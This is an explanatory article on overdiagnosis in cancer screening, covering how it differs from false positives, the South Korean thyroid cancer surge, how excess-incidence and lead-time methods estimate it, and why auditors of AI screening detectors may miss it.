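# Overdiagnosis by medical AI, and how to audit for it alongside underdiagnosis

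## What overdiagnosis is, and how it differs from a false alarm and a missed disease

Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a real disease that would never have caused the person symptoms or death. Most of it comes from screening, such as mammograms for breast cancer and CT scans for lung cancer. Screening tests people who feel well to find disease early, when treatment is more likely to work. Most of the evidence concerns cancer, but high blood pressure, diabetes and osteoporosis can also be overdiagnosed.

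Some screening programmes now use AI detectors, which score how suspicious a scan looks. Anyone auditing one will want to know how often it misses disease and how often it raises a false alarm, but neither rate measures overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed patient has the disease, so a biopsy confirms it and the case is counted as a success.

### How a real disease can be harmless

*Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) gives two explanations for overdiagnosis. Either the cancer never progresses (it may even shrink), or it progresses so slowly that the patient dies of something else before it causes symptoms.

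Some cancers stop growing or even shrink without treatment. Japan once ran a national programme to screen infants for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, and diagnoses in the screened age group rose almost fivefold. Oncologists offered watchful waiting to the parents of 17 infants whose tumours were small and not obviously doing damage. Eleven couples accepted, and all eleven tumours regressed. The group was tiny and selected, but the evidence is unusually direct because the doctors left the disease alone. Autopsies provide further evidence. Investigators in Finland cut thyroid glands from 101 autopsies into slices 2.5 millimetres apart and found papillary carcinoma, a form of thyroid cancer, in 36% of them. Welch and Black put the lifetime risk of dying of thyroid cancer, or of having it spread through the body, at about 0.1%, so very few of those tumours can have been on course to kill.

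A growing tumour can also be overdiagnosed, if the patient dies from another cause before it produces symptoms. Epidemiologists call death from another cause competing mortality. Let *S* be the number of years from detection until symptoms would appear, and *D* the number of years from detection until death from another cause. The diagnosis is an overdiagnosis if *D* < *S*. A cancer that never progresses fits the same rule, with *S* infinite. *S* is also the lead time, meaning how much earlier screening finds a disease than symptoms would have revealed it.

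Suppose a patient runs a 2% risk each year of dying of something else, and screening finds a tumour seven years before it would have caused symptoms. The chance that the patient dies of something else before symptoms appear is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. If a more sensitive test finds the tumour three years earlier, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For an older patient with the same tumour and a 5% yearly risk, the two figures are 30% and 40%. This is why Welch and Black say that even a fast-growing cancer may be overdiagnosed if the test finds it when it is very small or the patient has little time left to live.

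Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, estimated how often both routes lead to overdiagnosis. They fitted a model of how breast cancer develops to the records of 35,986 women, then used it to predict outcomes for women screened every two years from age 50 to 74. They estimated that 8.4% of the cancers found at the first screen were non-progressive, and that another 3.1% would have caused no symptoms before the woman died of another cause. At the last screen, the shares were 5.5% and 18.1%. The non-progressive shares are very uncertain (the interval around 8.4% runs from 0.3% to 26.4%), but the steep rise in the other share is to be expected as women age.

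Hofmann, in *Back to basics*, argues that death from another cause does not turn a diagnosis into an overdiagnosis. In his view, a patient who dies in a car crash before the disease shows itself was not overdiagnosed, because what matters is the uncertain prognosis of the condition itself. This is close to an older usage, described by Bulliard and Chiolero (2015) in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, which considered only the disease and ignored the patient's life expectancy. The car crash suits Hofmann's argument because it was unpredictable. Doctors also cannot predict which 74-year-olds will die of heart disease, but they know roughly how many will, and cancer surgery that cannot benefit those patients before they die only harms them. Hofmann's definition would also exclude most of the overdiagnosis that Ryser and colleagues estimated at age 74. For a screening tool that older people will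 use, the lifetime definition seems better.

### The ordinary accuracy table

To score a detector, an auditor needs a reference standard, which is whatever test or judgement the auditor takes as the truth, such as a pathologist's report on a biopsy. The auditor also needs a threshold, the score above which the detector's output counts as a flag. With those two things fixed, everyone screened falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented example with 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer:

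| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 true positives | 495 false positives |
| **Not flagged** | 10 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives |

The false-negative rate is the share of people with the disease that the detector fails to flag, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease that it flags, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, 90 out of 585, or about 15%. This value is low only because cancer is rare in a screened population, so false positives outnumber detected cancers even at a 5% false-positive rate.

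Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more people. The false-negative rate falls and the false-positive rate rises, though either may stay the same. In this example, raising the false-positive rate by even one percentage point means calling back 99 more people without cancer, about as many as have it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* about the criteria radiologists use for recalling women after a mammogram.

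### Splitting the disease column

Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014), in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, observed that evaluations of diagnostic tests usually measure how well a test separates disease from no disease, and seldom how well it identifies clinically important disease. The four-cell table has this limitation because it puts everyone with cancer in one column, whether or not the cancer would have caused harm.

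So split that column. Call a disease consequential if it would have harmed the person in their lifetime had nobody found it now, and inconsequential if it would not. Suppose that of the 100 cancers, 80 are consequential and 20 are not, and that the detector flags nine in ten of each:

| | Consequential cancer | Inconsequential cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 72 dangerous cancers found | 18 overdiagnosed | 495 false alarms |
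| **Not flagged** | 8 dangerous cancers missed | 2 spared | 9,405 left alone |

This assumes that every flag leads to a biopsy and that every biopsy finds the cancer if there is one. The 18 overdiagnosed people were among the 90 true positives, so they raised the detector's sensitivity (one minus the false-negative rate) and its positive predictive value. The two people in the cell below them were among the ten false negatives, so the auditor counted them as two of the detector's errors, even though they were better off not being flagged.

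If the developer changes the detector so that it flags all 20 inconsequential cancers, and nothing else changes, the false-negative rate drops from 10% to 8% and the positive predictive value rises slightly. The detector now looks better by the usual measures, but it finds the same dangerous cancers and overdiagnoses two more people. If it instead flags only 10 of the 20, the false-negative rate rises to 18%. Most auditors would reject that version, even though it misses no more dangerous cancers and spares eight people a diagnosis that would not have helped them.

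When a detector spares a patient overdiagnosis by not flagging a cancer, the result counts as an error only if someone knows about the cancer, as when a developer tests the detector on stored scans from patients with biopsy-proven disease. In live screening, nobody biopsies people the detector doesn't flag, so a cancer that is never discovered is recorded as no cancer.

Finding a consequential cancer does not guarantee a benefit either. The Lown Institute's *What exactly do we mean by overdiagnosis?* distinguishes overdiagnosis from finding a cancer that would have come to light anyway and that no treatment could have helped. Such cancers belong among the 72, because the six cells record only what the disease would have done, not whether treatment could have changed it.

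People were already treating every unflagged cancer as a failure before AI. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* notes that people mainly think of diagnostic error as underdiagnosis, the failure to find disease that is present.

### Three patients with the same flag

Ruth, Maria and Helen are three invented patients, all aged 68. They had mammograms on the same morning, and the detector gave all three the same score, well over the threshold.

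Ruth's biopsy shows a harmless lump, so the earlier alarm was a false positive. She has had a bad fortnight, but she does not have cancer and her doctor can tell her so.

Maria and Helen get pathology reports showing a small invasive cancer of the same size and grade, and both have surgery and radiotherapy. Without treatment, Maria's cancer would have spread and killed her at 75. Helen's would have grown so slowly that she would have died of a heart attack at 73 without ever noticing it. Treatment therefore saved Maria's life but only harmed Helen.

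No one in the clinic can know this, because the pathologist sees only what the cells look like on the day of the biopsy, and the two women differ in what would have happened over the following years without treatment. Once both are treated, no one can observe what would have happened. When Helen dies at 73 with no sign of cancer, her record looks like that of a woman whose treatment worked. William Black told Dartmouth Medicine that an overdiagnosed person "will think they've been cured". According to Welch and Black, overdiagnosis can be identified for certain only if the patient goes untreated and then dies of something else.

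Doctors can estimate how likely some tumours are to cause harm. A pathologist can sometimes recognise a tumour with a very low risk of recurrence, and Hofmann cites a figure of about 18% for the chance that a localised, low-grade prostate cancer will progress to cause harm over 20 years or more. That figure is useful to a man deciding about surgery, but he can't know from it whether his own cancer will cause harm.

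Carter, Degeling and colleagues, in *A definition and ethical evaluation of overdiagnosis*, use a similar pair of women to argue that overdiagnosis should be defined for populations rather than individuals. They say a condition is being overdiagnosed in a population when people there are receiving the diagnosis, the relevant professional community would accept it as correct, and the label or the resulting treatment does more harm than good. They use "accept as correct" rather than "true" because professions negotiate where disease begins and revise the line over time. Overdiagnosis and false positives may therefore be impossible to tell apart in the early days of a new technology, before any such standard exists.

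It is hard to fault their argument that researchers can only estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups. The "on balance" clause is harder to use in an audit. Taken literally, it means that a screening programme that saves many people like Maria and harms a few like Helen has no overdiagnosis, because the overall balance is favourable. But Helen still lost her breast for nothing, and an auditor comparing two detectors needs to count her. It works better to define overdiagnosis by what would have happened to the person without the diagnosis, accept that only group figures are available, and weigh the benefits against the harms separately.

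### Neighbouring terms

Authors use "overdiagnosis" and related terms inconsistently. In *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition*, Carter, Rogers and colleagues (2015) found no agreed definition. They complained that the word was used both for one narrow problem and for everything wrong with excessive medicine, and proposed "too much medicine" for the broader meaning. In *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025) say the definition is still debated.

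Misdiagnosis is the easiest to distinguish from overdiagnosis, in which the diagnosis is correct. A misdiagnosis is wrong, as when a patient with a fever is diagnosed with malaria but has something else.

Overtreatment is treatment that brings no net benefit. It often follows overdiagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a viral infection is overtreating without overdiagnosing. Overdiagnosis can also occur without overtreatment. A man with low-risk prostate cancer may have been overdiagnosed even if he chooses monitoring over surgery.

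Widening the definition of a disease creates patients by moving the line between sick and well. When the threshold for high blood pressure fell from 160/100 to 140/90, people whose readings had not changed became hypertensive. Some researchers count such diagnoses as overdiagnosis. In *De‐diagnosing chronic lymphocytic leukaemia*, Johnstone, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue that the current criteria for that blood cancer lead to overdiagnosis and should change. The Lown Institute relays two terms that separate this problem from Helen's. Misclassification means that the line is in the wrong place, while maldetection, which was Helen's problem, means that the test cannot tell important disease from unimportant disease.

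"Over-detection" is the term to be most careful with, because its definition varies between papers, so reported reductions in it may not be comparable. Carter, Rogers and colleagues use it for a test finding that brings the person no net benefit and may become an overdiagnosis. Yaffe and Mainprize (2022), in *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, use it for Helen's case, and reserve "overdiagnosis" for a pathologist's failure to tell an aggressive tumour from an indolent one. Wang and colleagues use it for a suspicious finding that turns out to be benign, as in Ruth's case.

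Even the term "overdiagnosis" sometimes includes false alarms. *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians*, on lung nodules, defines the term in the usual way but then also applies it to benign nodules that doctors treat as cancer. Many fairness audits of medical AI, which compare a detector's errors across groups of patients, go further and use "overdiagnosis" to mean the false-positive rate, which counts Ruth but not Helen.

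## What overdiagnosis costs patients and health systems

### Costs to the patient

The harm begins with the diagnosis itself. Piessens and colleagues list fear, anxiety, sometimes stigma, and difficulty getting life or health insurance. A cancer diagnosis also affects relatives. If Helen has daughters, they may now think they are at higher risk. *My healthy future*, a briefing from the PHG Foundation, a British health-policy think tank, notes that overdiagnosis has psychological effects similar to those of any other correct diagnosis.

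Treatment usually does more damage. Helen ran all the risks of anaesthesia, surgery and radiotherapy with no possible benefit to set against them.

Some patients have active surveillance instead, with regular tests and treatment only if the disease progresses. This is much milder than surgery, but Piessens and colleagues point out that the repeated tests cause anxiety and carry some physical risk, and that many patients eventually have treatment anyway.

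### Costs to the health system

Every overdiagnosed patient uses appointments, scans, operating time and often years of follow-up. Bulliard and Chiolero warn that this draws care away from the most severely ill. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) cites figures showing that the yearly economic burden of thyroid cancer in the country rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1,724 million in 2010. Most of the increase was spent on finding and treating small tumours.

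### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but clinics often offered a thyroid ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. Gilbert Welch, who co-wrote the article, told The ASCO Post that the scan was easy to sell. Clinics already had the machines, patients paid out of pocket, and the nodules it found led to profitable biopsies. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer*, which drew on a national survey, found that people who went for breast screening were more likely to have a thyroid scan as well.

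There were many thyroid cancers to find, since more than a third of the Finnish autopsies described earlier had revealed one. Park, Oh and colleagues reviewed the records of 5,796 Korean patients diagnosed with thyroid cancer in 1999, 2005 or 2008. Between 1999 and 2008, incidence rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people. Tumours smaller than 20 millimetres accounted for 94% of the rise.

In Korea, Park, Oh and colleagues found no increase in thyroid tumours of 30 millimetres or more that were found because of symptoms, and hardly any increase in cancers that had spread to distant organs. These findings support overdiagnosis as the main cause of the increase there. Some researchers had doubted that explanation for such increases, because large tumours had also become more common in the United States. Many of the extra tumours in Korea had already reached nearby lymph nodes, which doctors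 usually treat as a bad sign. If most of those were harmless too, as the death figures suggest, an auditor cannot assume that a thyroid cancer would have harmed the patient just because it had reached the lymph nodes.

Diagnoses went on rising until 2012. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, used national insurance and death records to count what happened to adults aged 20 and over:

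| Year | New diagnoses | Patients with complications of thyroid surgery | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2009 | 32,480 | 5,654 | 342 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

Diagnoses nearly tripled in six years, while deaths stayed between 300 and 400 a year. If the scans had been catching many cancers that would otherwise have killed, deaths should have fallen noticeably. Park, Jung and colleagues report in *Cancer Statistics in Korea* that the death rate has fallen slowly since 2003, so the scans may have prevented some deaths. But the rate was already only about one per 100,000 adults, so there were few deaths to prevent.

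Kang and colleagues also compared income groups. In 2012 the richest fifth of adults had 148 thyroid cancer diagnoses per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85, yet the poorest had the highest death rate from the disease. Richer people were also about twice as likely to have been scanned. Lung cancer and stroke, which are harder to overdiagnose, were both more common and more deadly among poorer people, so scans may not be the reason richer people had a lower death rate from thyroid cancer.

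*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) covers 434,228 people diagnosed with thyroid cancer. About 93% of them had surgery, 66% had the whole thyroid removed, which means taking replacement hormone for life, and 44% had radioactive iodine. Surgery can also damage the nearby glands that control calcium in the blood, a condition called hypoparathyroidism. In insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans, cited in the *New England Journal* article, 11% had hypoparathyroidism after surgery and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. The table includes these same two complications, but only if the patient needed care for them more than 30 days after the operation.

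*Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* reports that incidence began to fall in 2012, two years before the public debate about overdiagnosis. The Korean Thyroid Association had revised its guidelines in 2010 to limit needle biopsies. Screening had not yet declined, since 19% of adults surveyed in 2014 reported a thyroid screen in the previous two years, up from 17% in 2012. The early fall therefore probably came from doctors biopsying fewer nodules. In 2014 some Korean doctors publicly opposed thyroid screening, and incidence began to fall much faster. Among adults, it went from 115 per 100,000 in 2012 to 111 in 2013 and 64 in 2015.

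Operations fell even more than diagnoses. Shim (2020), in *Incidence of hypoparathyroidism on the wane*, reports that thyroid removals fell from 70 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 22 in 2016, and hypoparathyroidism cases from 7.0 to 3.3.

Thyroid cancer incidence has been rising again since 2016, and the disease has been the country's most common cancer since 2019. Doctors diagnosed 35,440 cases in 2023, about ten times as many as in 1999, according to *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*.

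All this happened without AI. *Artificial intelligence for clinical decision support in neurology* (Pedersen, Verspoor and colleagues, 2020) cites Korea as a warning that a more sensitive diagnostic technology can cause overdiagnosis whether or not it uses AI.

### Why survival figures improve

Overdiagnosis makes survival figures look better even when nobody lives longer. Suppose a region finds 100 cancers a year, all of them harmful, and 60 of the patients are alive five years later. Five-year survival is 60%. The region then buys a more sensitive detector, which finds the same 100 cancers plus 50 harmless ones. All 50 extra patients are alive after five years, so survival rises to 110 out of 150, or 73%. But 40 people still die, and the region's cancer death rate does not change because it is calculated from the whole population, not only from those diagnosed.

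Korea's national figures show the effect on a smaller scale. Park, Jung and colleagues put five-year survival for all cancers, relative to the general population, at 72.9% for 2018 to 2022, and at 68.7% without thyroid cancer. Much of Korea's progress is real, since survival has risen steeply since the 1990s even without thyroid cancer, and the death rate from all cancers has fallen by about two-fifths since 1999. But thyroid cancer still adds about four percentage points to the overall survival figure. In January 2026 the health ministry's director of public health policy credited early screening and treatment for the latest figure, 73.7%, according to Asia Business Daily's *One in 19 Koreans Has Experienced Cancer*.

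Five-year relative survival for thyroid cancer was 100.1%, according to The Statesman's *5-yr survival rate for cancer patients in S. Korea reaches 72.9 pc*, which means patients were slightly more likely to survive five years than the general population. The most likely reason is that people who pay for optional scans are richer and healthier than average.

When overdiagnosis falls, the same arithmetic makes outcomes look worse. Kim and colleagues found that thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years rose from 0.76 among patients diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018, and they worry that doctors may now be overlooking high-risk patients. But some rise was inevitable, because incidence had fallen by about 45% from its peak. If none of the patients who were no longer being diagnosed would have died of the disease, that drop alone would raise the rate to about 1.4. Kim and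 colleagues also followed the 2018 patients for two years at most, so deaths from cancers that were already advanced at diagnosis weigh more heavily in that group. It isn't clear whether this explains the rest of the rise. The death rate in the whole population kept falling, which makes a large number of missed cancers unlikely, but thyroid cancer can take many years to kill, so some deaths from missed cancers might not have occurred yet.

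### Why the harm goes unnoticed

When a detector misses a cancer, the patient eventually comes back with symptoms. A radiologist may then find the tumour on the old scan, and the patient may complain or sue.

An overdiagnosed patient has no reason to do either. Helen thinks the mammogram saved her life, and even if she suspected otherwise, she could not prove it. The PHG Foundation notes that people find it hard not to believe that screening saved them, even when treatment has left them with side effects. A Korean patient with hypoparathyroidism knows that the operation damaged her, but she probably accepts the damage because she thinks the operation saved her from cancer.

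Doctors therefore hear about missed diagnoses but not about overdiagnosis. Bulliard and Chiolero list fear of missing a diagnosis and fear of litigation among the causes of overdiagnosis. Piessens and colleagues describe GPs who discouraged prostate cancer testing to protect their patients and then feared being blamed for a missed cancer. Other GPs saw more testing as the safer choice, and one said, "If you don't overdiagnose, the alternative is to underdiagnose."

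An auditor who relies on complaints, incident reports and legal claims will therefore find missed cancers but almost no overdiagnosis. A detector that overdiagnoses heavily could have no complaints against it and many grateful patients.

### What clinicians know about it

Piessens and colleagues reviewed 23 publications on what health professionals know and think about overdiagnosis from screening. None tested whether they understood the concept correctly. When questionnaires mentioned overdiagnosis, 57% to 92% of respondents said they were aware of it. In one American study, primary care clinicians had to list the harms of screening without prompts. Only 28% mentioned overdiagnosis for prostate cancer, and 8% for colorectal cancer. The unprompted figures are probably a better guide to what clinicians think about when they offer a test.

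Some GPs and screening experts have misunderstood overdiagnosis. French GPs in one focus-group study seemed to confuse it with false positives. In a Spanish study, some screening experts argued that overdiagnosis was an illusion that arose when a biopsy removed the whole cancer and left nothing for the surgeon to find.

Clinicians also say they discuss overdiagnosis with patients more often than observation suggests. In most surveys, 69% to 83% of clinicians said they discussed it before screening, but when researchers observed German gynaecologists being asked about the harms of mammography, none mentioned it. The evidence is thin and comes entirely from cancer screening in high-income countries. Still, an auditor should not assume that the clinicians using a detector will notice overdiagnosis or warn patients about it.

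### The case that the worry is overdone

Many clinicians who understand overdiagnosis do not think it matters much. Some in the studies reviewed by Piessens and colleagues called it a necessary evil, and others said finding small cancers was the whole purpose of screening. A few saw a benefit, because a woman with an overdiagnosed breast cancer may be at higher risk of a second one and could take a preventive drug.

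The thoracic surgeon Frederic Grannis argues in *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (2026) that some estimates of overdiagnosis have been far too high. In 2007, Welch and other physicians suggested that as many as 80% of lung cancers found by CT screening might be overdiagnosed. According to Grannis, a large American trial later found only 1% more lung cancers in the group that had CT scans. The two percentages measure different things, but that can't account for such a wide gap. Grannis is right that estimates of overdiagnosis need as much scrutiny as estimates of lives saved.

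Grannis also reports clinicians' concern that publicity about overdiagnosis frightens people away from useful screening, and that some are diagnosed too late as a result. This is plausible, and some of the professionals in Piessens and colleagues' review kept quiet about overdiagnosis for the same reason. But Grannis gives no figures for how many people have avoided screening or died because of such publicity. Evidence from Korea can't settle the question, because thyroid screening had little benefit, whereas fewer mammograms could well mean more deaths from breast cancer.

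His other argument is that doctors can now monitor slow-growing cancers instead of treating them. Monitoring reduces the harm when patients and doctors choose it, though the patient still has the diagnosis and the repeated tests. But in Korea, 85% of thyroid cancer patients diagnosed in 2018 still had thyroid surgery, down from 92% of those diagnosed in 2012, and some of those who didn't have surgery may have been too ill for it. Surgeons had also become more sparing, and by 2018 more than half of thyroid operations left part of the gland in place.

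## Estimating overdiagnosis when no single case can be identified

Researchers can estimate how many patients were overdiagnosed, even though they can't identify which ones. They can count how many more cancers doctors diagnose in a screened group than in a similar unscreened one. Or they can model how cancers develop and calculate how many would have caused no symptoms before the patient died of something else. Ryser and colleagues cite estimates for mammography ranging from 0% to 54%. Much of that variation comes from how researchers count overdiagnosis, though screening programmes also differ.

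### Counting the extra diagnoses

The excess incidence method works best in a randomised trial. The organisers screen one group for some years and leave a similar control group unscreened, then stop screening and keep counting diagnoses in both groups.

The screened group is ahead at first because screening finds cancers early. Once screening stops, its diagnoses fall below the control group's, since doctors have already found many of the cancers that would now be causing symptoms. Epidemiologists call this dip the compensatory drop. The control group catches up, and any excess that never disappears is overdiagnosis. Here is an invented trial with 10,000 women in each group and ten years of screening:

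| Years since the start | Diagnoses so far, screened group | Diagnoses so far, control group | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (screening stops) | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 15 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 20 | 640 | 620 | 20 |
| 25 | 800 | 780 | 20 |

At year 10, the 100 extra diagnoses consist of 80 cancers that would have been diagnosed later anyway and 20 that never would have been. Over the next ten years, doctors diagnose the 80 corresponding cancers in the control group as they cause symptoms, so the excess falls to 20 and stays there.

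A researcher who stopped counting at year 10 would report five times the true amount of overdiagnosis. *Overdiagnosis of breast cancer in the Norwegian Breast Cancer Screening Program* cites an estimate for Norway that fell from 25% to 15% once researchers included the compensatory drop. Slow-growing disease needs the longest follow-up, and *Influence of follow up screening age interval and compliance* (2026) recommends at least 20 years for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are confined to a milk duct and may or may not become invasive cancer.

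Screening the control group, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. Suppose that at year 10 the organisers offer every woman in the control group a mammogram. That group has about 20 harmless cancers, and the mammograms find 15 of them. The final excess is 5 instead of 20, even though screening has overdiagnosed 35 women in total. *Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* cites a review of the eight mammography trials. The review found that an excess remained for many years in recent trials that left the control group unscreened, but found no evidence of overdiagnosis in those that screened it. If the screened group keeps having mammograms after the trial, its cancers continue to be diagnosed earlier than the control group's, and the estimate is too high.

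The third choice is the denominator. Suppose screening found 250 of the 400 cancers diagnosed in the screened group by year 10, and the other 150 came to light between screens or in women who skipped their appointments. The same 20 overdiagnosed women are then:

- 8% of the 250 screen-detected cancers
- 5% of the 400 cancers diagnosed during the screening years
- 2.6% more cancers than the 780 in the control group over 25 years

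*Quantification of overdiagnosis in randomised trials of cancer screening* (Voss, Krag and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the number of cancers per woman in the control group from the number per woman in the group offered screening, then divides the difference by the number of screen-detected cancers per woman offered screening. In the Canadian mammography trial, which had about 45,000 women in each group, doctors diagnosed 3,250 cancers in the group offered screening, including 484 found by screening, and 3,133 in the control group. The formula gives (7.23% − 6.98%) / 1.08%, or about 24%. The same excess is under 4% of all the cancers in the control group.

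The Canadian figures also show how uncertain these estimates are. The result comes from a difference of 117 cancers between the two groups, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 80 between groups with as many cancers as these had.

Researchers also report overdiagnosis as a percentage in two forms that are easy to confuse. If screening raises the number of women diagnosed from 100 to 150 through overdiagnosis, diagnoses increase by 50%, but 33% of the diagnosed women (50 of 150) are overdiagnosed. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* favors the second form because it gives the probability that a particular cancer is overdiagnosed.

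For auditing a detector, screen-detected cancers are the most useful denominator, because those are the cancers the detector can affect.

### Modelling the lives that screening interrupted

The alternative, often called the lead-time method, doesn't need an unscreened group. Ryser and colleagues fitted a model with four kinds of unknown: how often silent cancers begin at each age, what share of them never progress, how long the others stay silent before causing symptoms, and how likely screening is to find a silent cancer.

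Ryser and colleagues estimated these unknowns from women's screening records. If a woman has three clear mammograms before a fourth finds cancer, the cancer may have begun after the third, or it may have begun earlier and been missed at least once. For any given values of the unknowns, the model gives the probability of her record. The researchers looked for the values that best explained all the women's records, using earlier studies to guide the estimate of how much screening misses. They estimated that progressive cancers cause no symptoms for 6.6 years on average and that screening finds 81% of the cancers present.

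They then simulated screening every two years from age 50 to 74, using life tables to estimate each woman's chance of dying of something else. They estimated that 15.4% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed (uncertainty interval 9.4% to 26.5%). Non-progressive cancers accounted for 6.1 percentage points, and deaths from other causes for the remaining 9.3.

The earlier example of competing mortality used a fixed lead time. If progressive cancers instead cause symptoms at a constant rate, after *s* years on average, and a woman's yearly risk of dying of something else is *m*, the chance that she dies before symptoms appear is *ms* / (1 + *ms*). If *m* is again 2% and *s* is 6.6 years, that chance is about 12%. Older screening trials suggested that *s* was two to four years, and at 3 years the chance is only about 6%. Ryser and colleagues think their longer estimate of 6.6 years reflects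 better mammography and the inclusion of DCIS.

The non-progressive share is the least certain part of the estimate. In screening records, a cancer that never progresses is hard to distinguish from one that progresses very slowly, because both can be found at a screen and neither is likely to cause symptoms between screens. Ryser and colleagues used a model that they had checked for this problem, but the interval around their 6.1% estimate still runs from 0.2% to 20.1%. About half the women had only one mammogram, which probably added to the uncertainty. When the researchers assumed that every cancer progresses, their estimate of total overdiagnosis fell to 10.9%. The share due to deaths from other causes is more certain because life tables are reliable, though it still depends on the estimated silent period.

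Voss and colleagues warn that models used to estimate overdiagnosis tend to include overdiagnosed cancers when calculating lead time. Ryser and colleagues reply, in effect, that the excess-incidence method overestimates overdiagnosis except under conditions that researchers rarely meet.

The two methods can also be combined. Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of age on prostate cancer overdiagnosis*, measured the excess in a randomised trial 15 years after a single round of prostate screening. The excess was 11.7% of the cancers found at that screen (interval 0% to 26.7%). They then used death rates from other causes, taken from life tables, to project overdiagnosis for men of different ages, and found that it rose steeply in older men. This approach seems sensible because the excess is hard to model and deaths from other causes would take decades to observe.

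### Why the Danish estimates disagree

Denmark has some of the best data from outside a trial for the counting method. Copenhagen began inviting women aged 50 to 69 for mammograms in 1991, and the Funen region followed in 1993. These programmes and a small neighbouring one covered about 20% of Danish women in that age range. The rest of the country did not start until late 2007, so for up to 17 years researchers could compare screened and unscreened regions that shared a health system and registers.

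Researchers have argued for more than twenty years over how much overdiagnosis breast screening causes in Denmark. *Breast cancer incidence after the start of mammography screening in Denmark* (Olsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2003) found that diagnoses peaked during the first round of screening and fell afterwards. *Overdiagnosis of breast cancer in Denmark* (Zahl, 2004) disputed the claim that screening there caused no overdiagnosis, citing increases of 17% and 19% read from the published graphs. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) estimated overdiagnosis at about a third. *The overdiagnosis nightmare* (Ciatto, 2009) replied that 5–10% was more likely and that adjusting for lead time might have improved the estimate.

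The low estimate now comes mainly from Lynge, Beau and colleagues (2020), in *Breast cancer mortality and overdiagnosis after implementation of population-based screening in Denmark*. They followed women from their first invitation until at least eight years after they became too old for screening. To allow for background trends, they divided the change in diagnoses in the screened region by the change elsewhere. If diagnoses had risen by 30% in Copenhagen and by 25% in the unscreened regions, for example, the excess would be 1.30 / 1.25, or 4%. This is what they found at each stage:

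| Stage | Copenhagen | Funen |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | +106% | +84% |
| Later screens | +4% | +14% |
| First 4 years after screening age | −20% | −33% |
| Next 4 years | −9% | −22% |
| After that | −1% | −2% |

As in the invented trial, an early excess was followed by a drop and then a return to normal. Over the whole period, the two programmes together led to 2.3% more breast cancer diagnoses than expected. Lynge and colleagues convert this excess to 6–7% of screen-detected cancers.

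*Breast Cancer Screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and colleagues, 2017) gives the high estimate. It compares average yearly diagnoses before and after screening began, scaled to the number of Danish women in 2010, and separates small tumours, up to 20 millimetres, from larger ones.

Among women aged 50 to 84, small tumours rose by 1,151 a year in the screened regions and 466 elsewhere, a difference of 685. Large tumours rose by 73 in the screened regions and 487 elsewhere, a difference of 414 in the other direction. If screening caught those 414 tumours while they were small, they were not overdiagnosed, and subtracting them from the 685 leaves an excess of 271. Adding about 180 cases of DCIS gives about 450 overdiagnosed women a year, or 24.4% of the 1,844 cancers expected among women aged 50 to 69 without screening.

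Jørgensen and colleagues prefer a second calculation, which does not attribute the difference in large tumours to screening. They point out that the same difference appeared among women aged 35 to 49, who were too young to be invited. Among them, large tumours became 61% more common in the unscreened regions and 22% less common in the screened ones, so something other than screening must have caused the difference. They therefore counted only small tumours and DCIS in women aged 50 to 69. This gave 891 overdiagnosed women a year, an increase of 48.3%. Since 48.3 is about a third of 148.3, they concluded that one in three women diagnosed in that age group was overdiagnosed.

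Lynge and colleagues object to the assumption that screening affects only small tumours, and say the calculations contain several methodological mistakes. But the evidence from younger women is a serious argument. Lynge and colleagues also used women below screening age to adjust for regional differences, but only those within five years of it.

The two sides also disagree about whether the compensatory drop happened at all. The 48.3% calculation leaves out women over 69, so a drop at those ages could not reduce it. Jørgensen and colleagues say they looked for a drop and found none, as small tumours after age 70 increased slightly more in the screened regions than elsewhere. But their averages for women aged 70 to 84 cover the years from the start of screening to 2010. They therefore include women who could not contribute to a drop because they were already too old for screening when the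 programme began, such as a Copenhagen woman who was 80 in 1995. Jørgensen and colleagues answer that nearly all women in that age group had been invited to screening by 2007, and that they also saw no drop when they followed a single cohort for ten years after screening.

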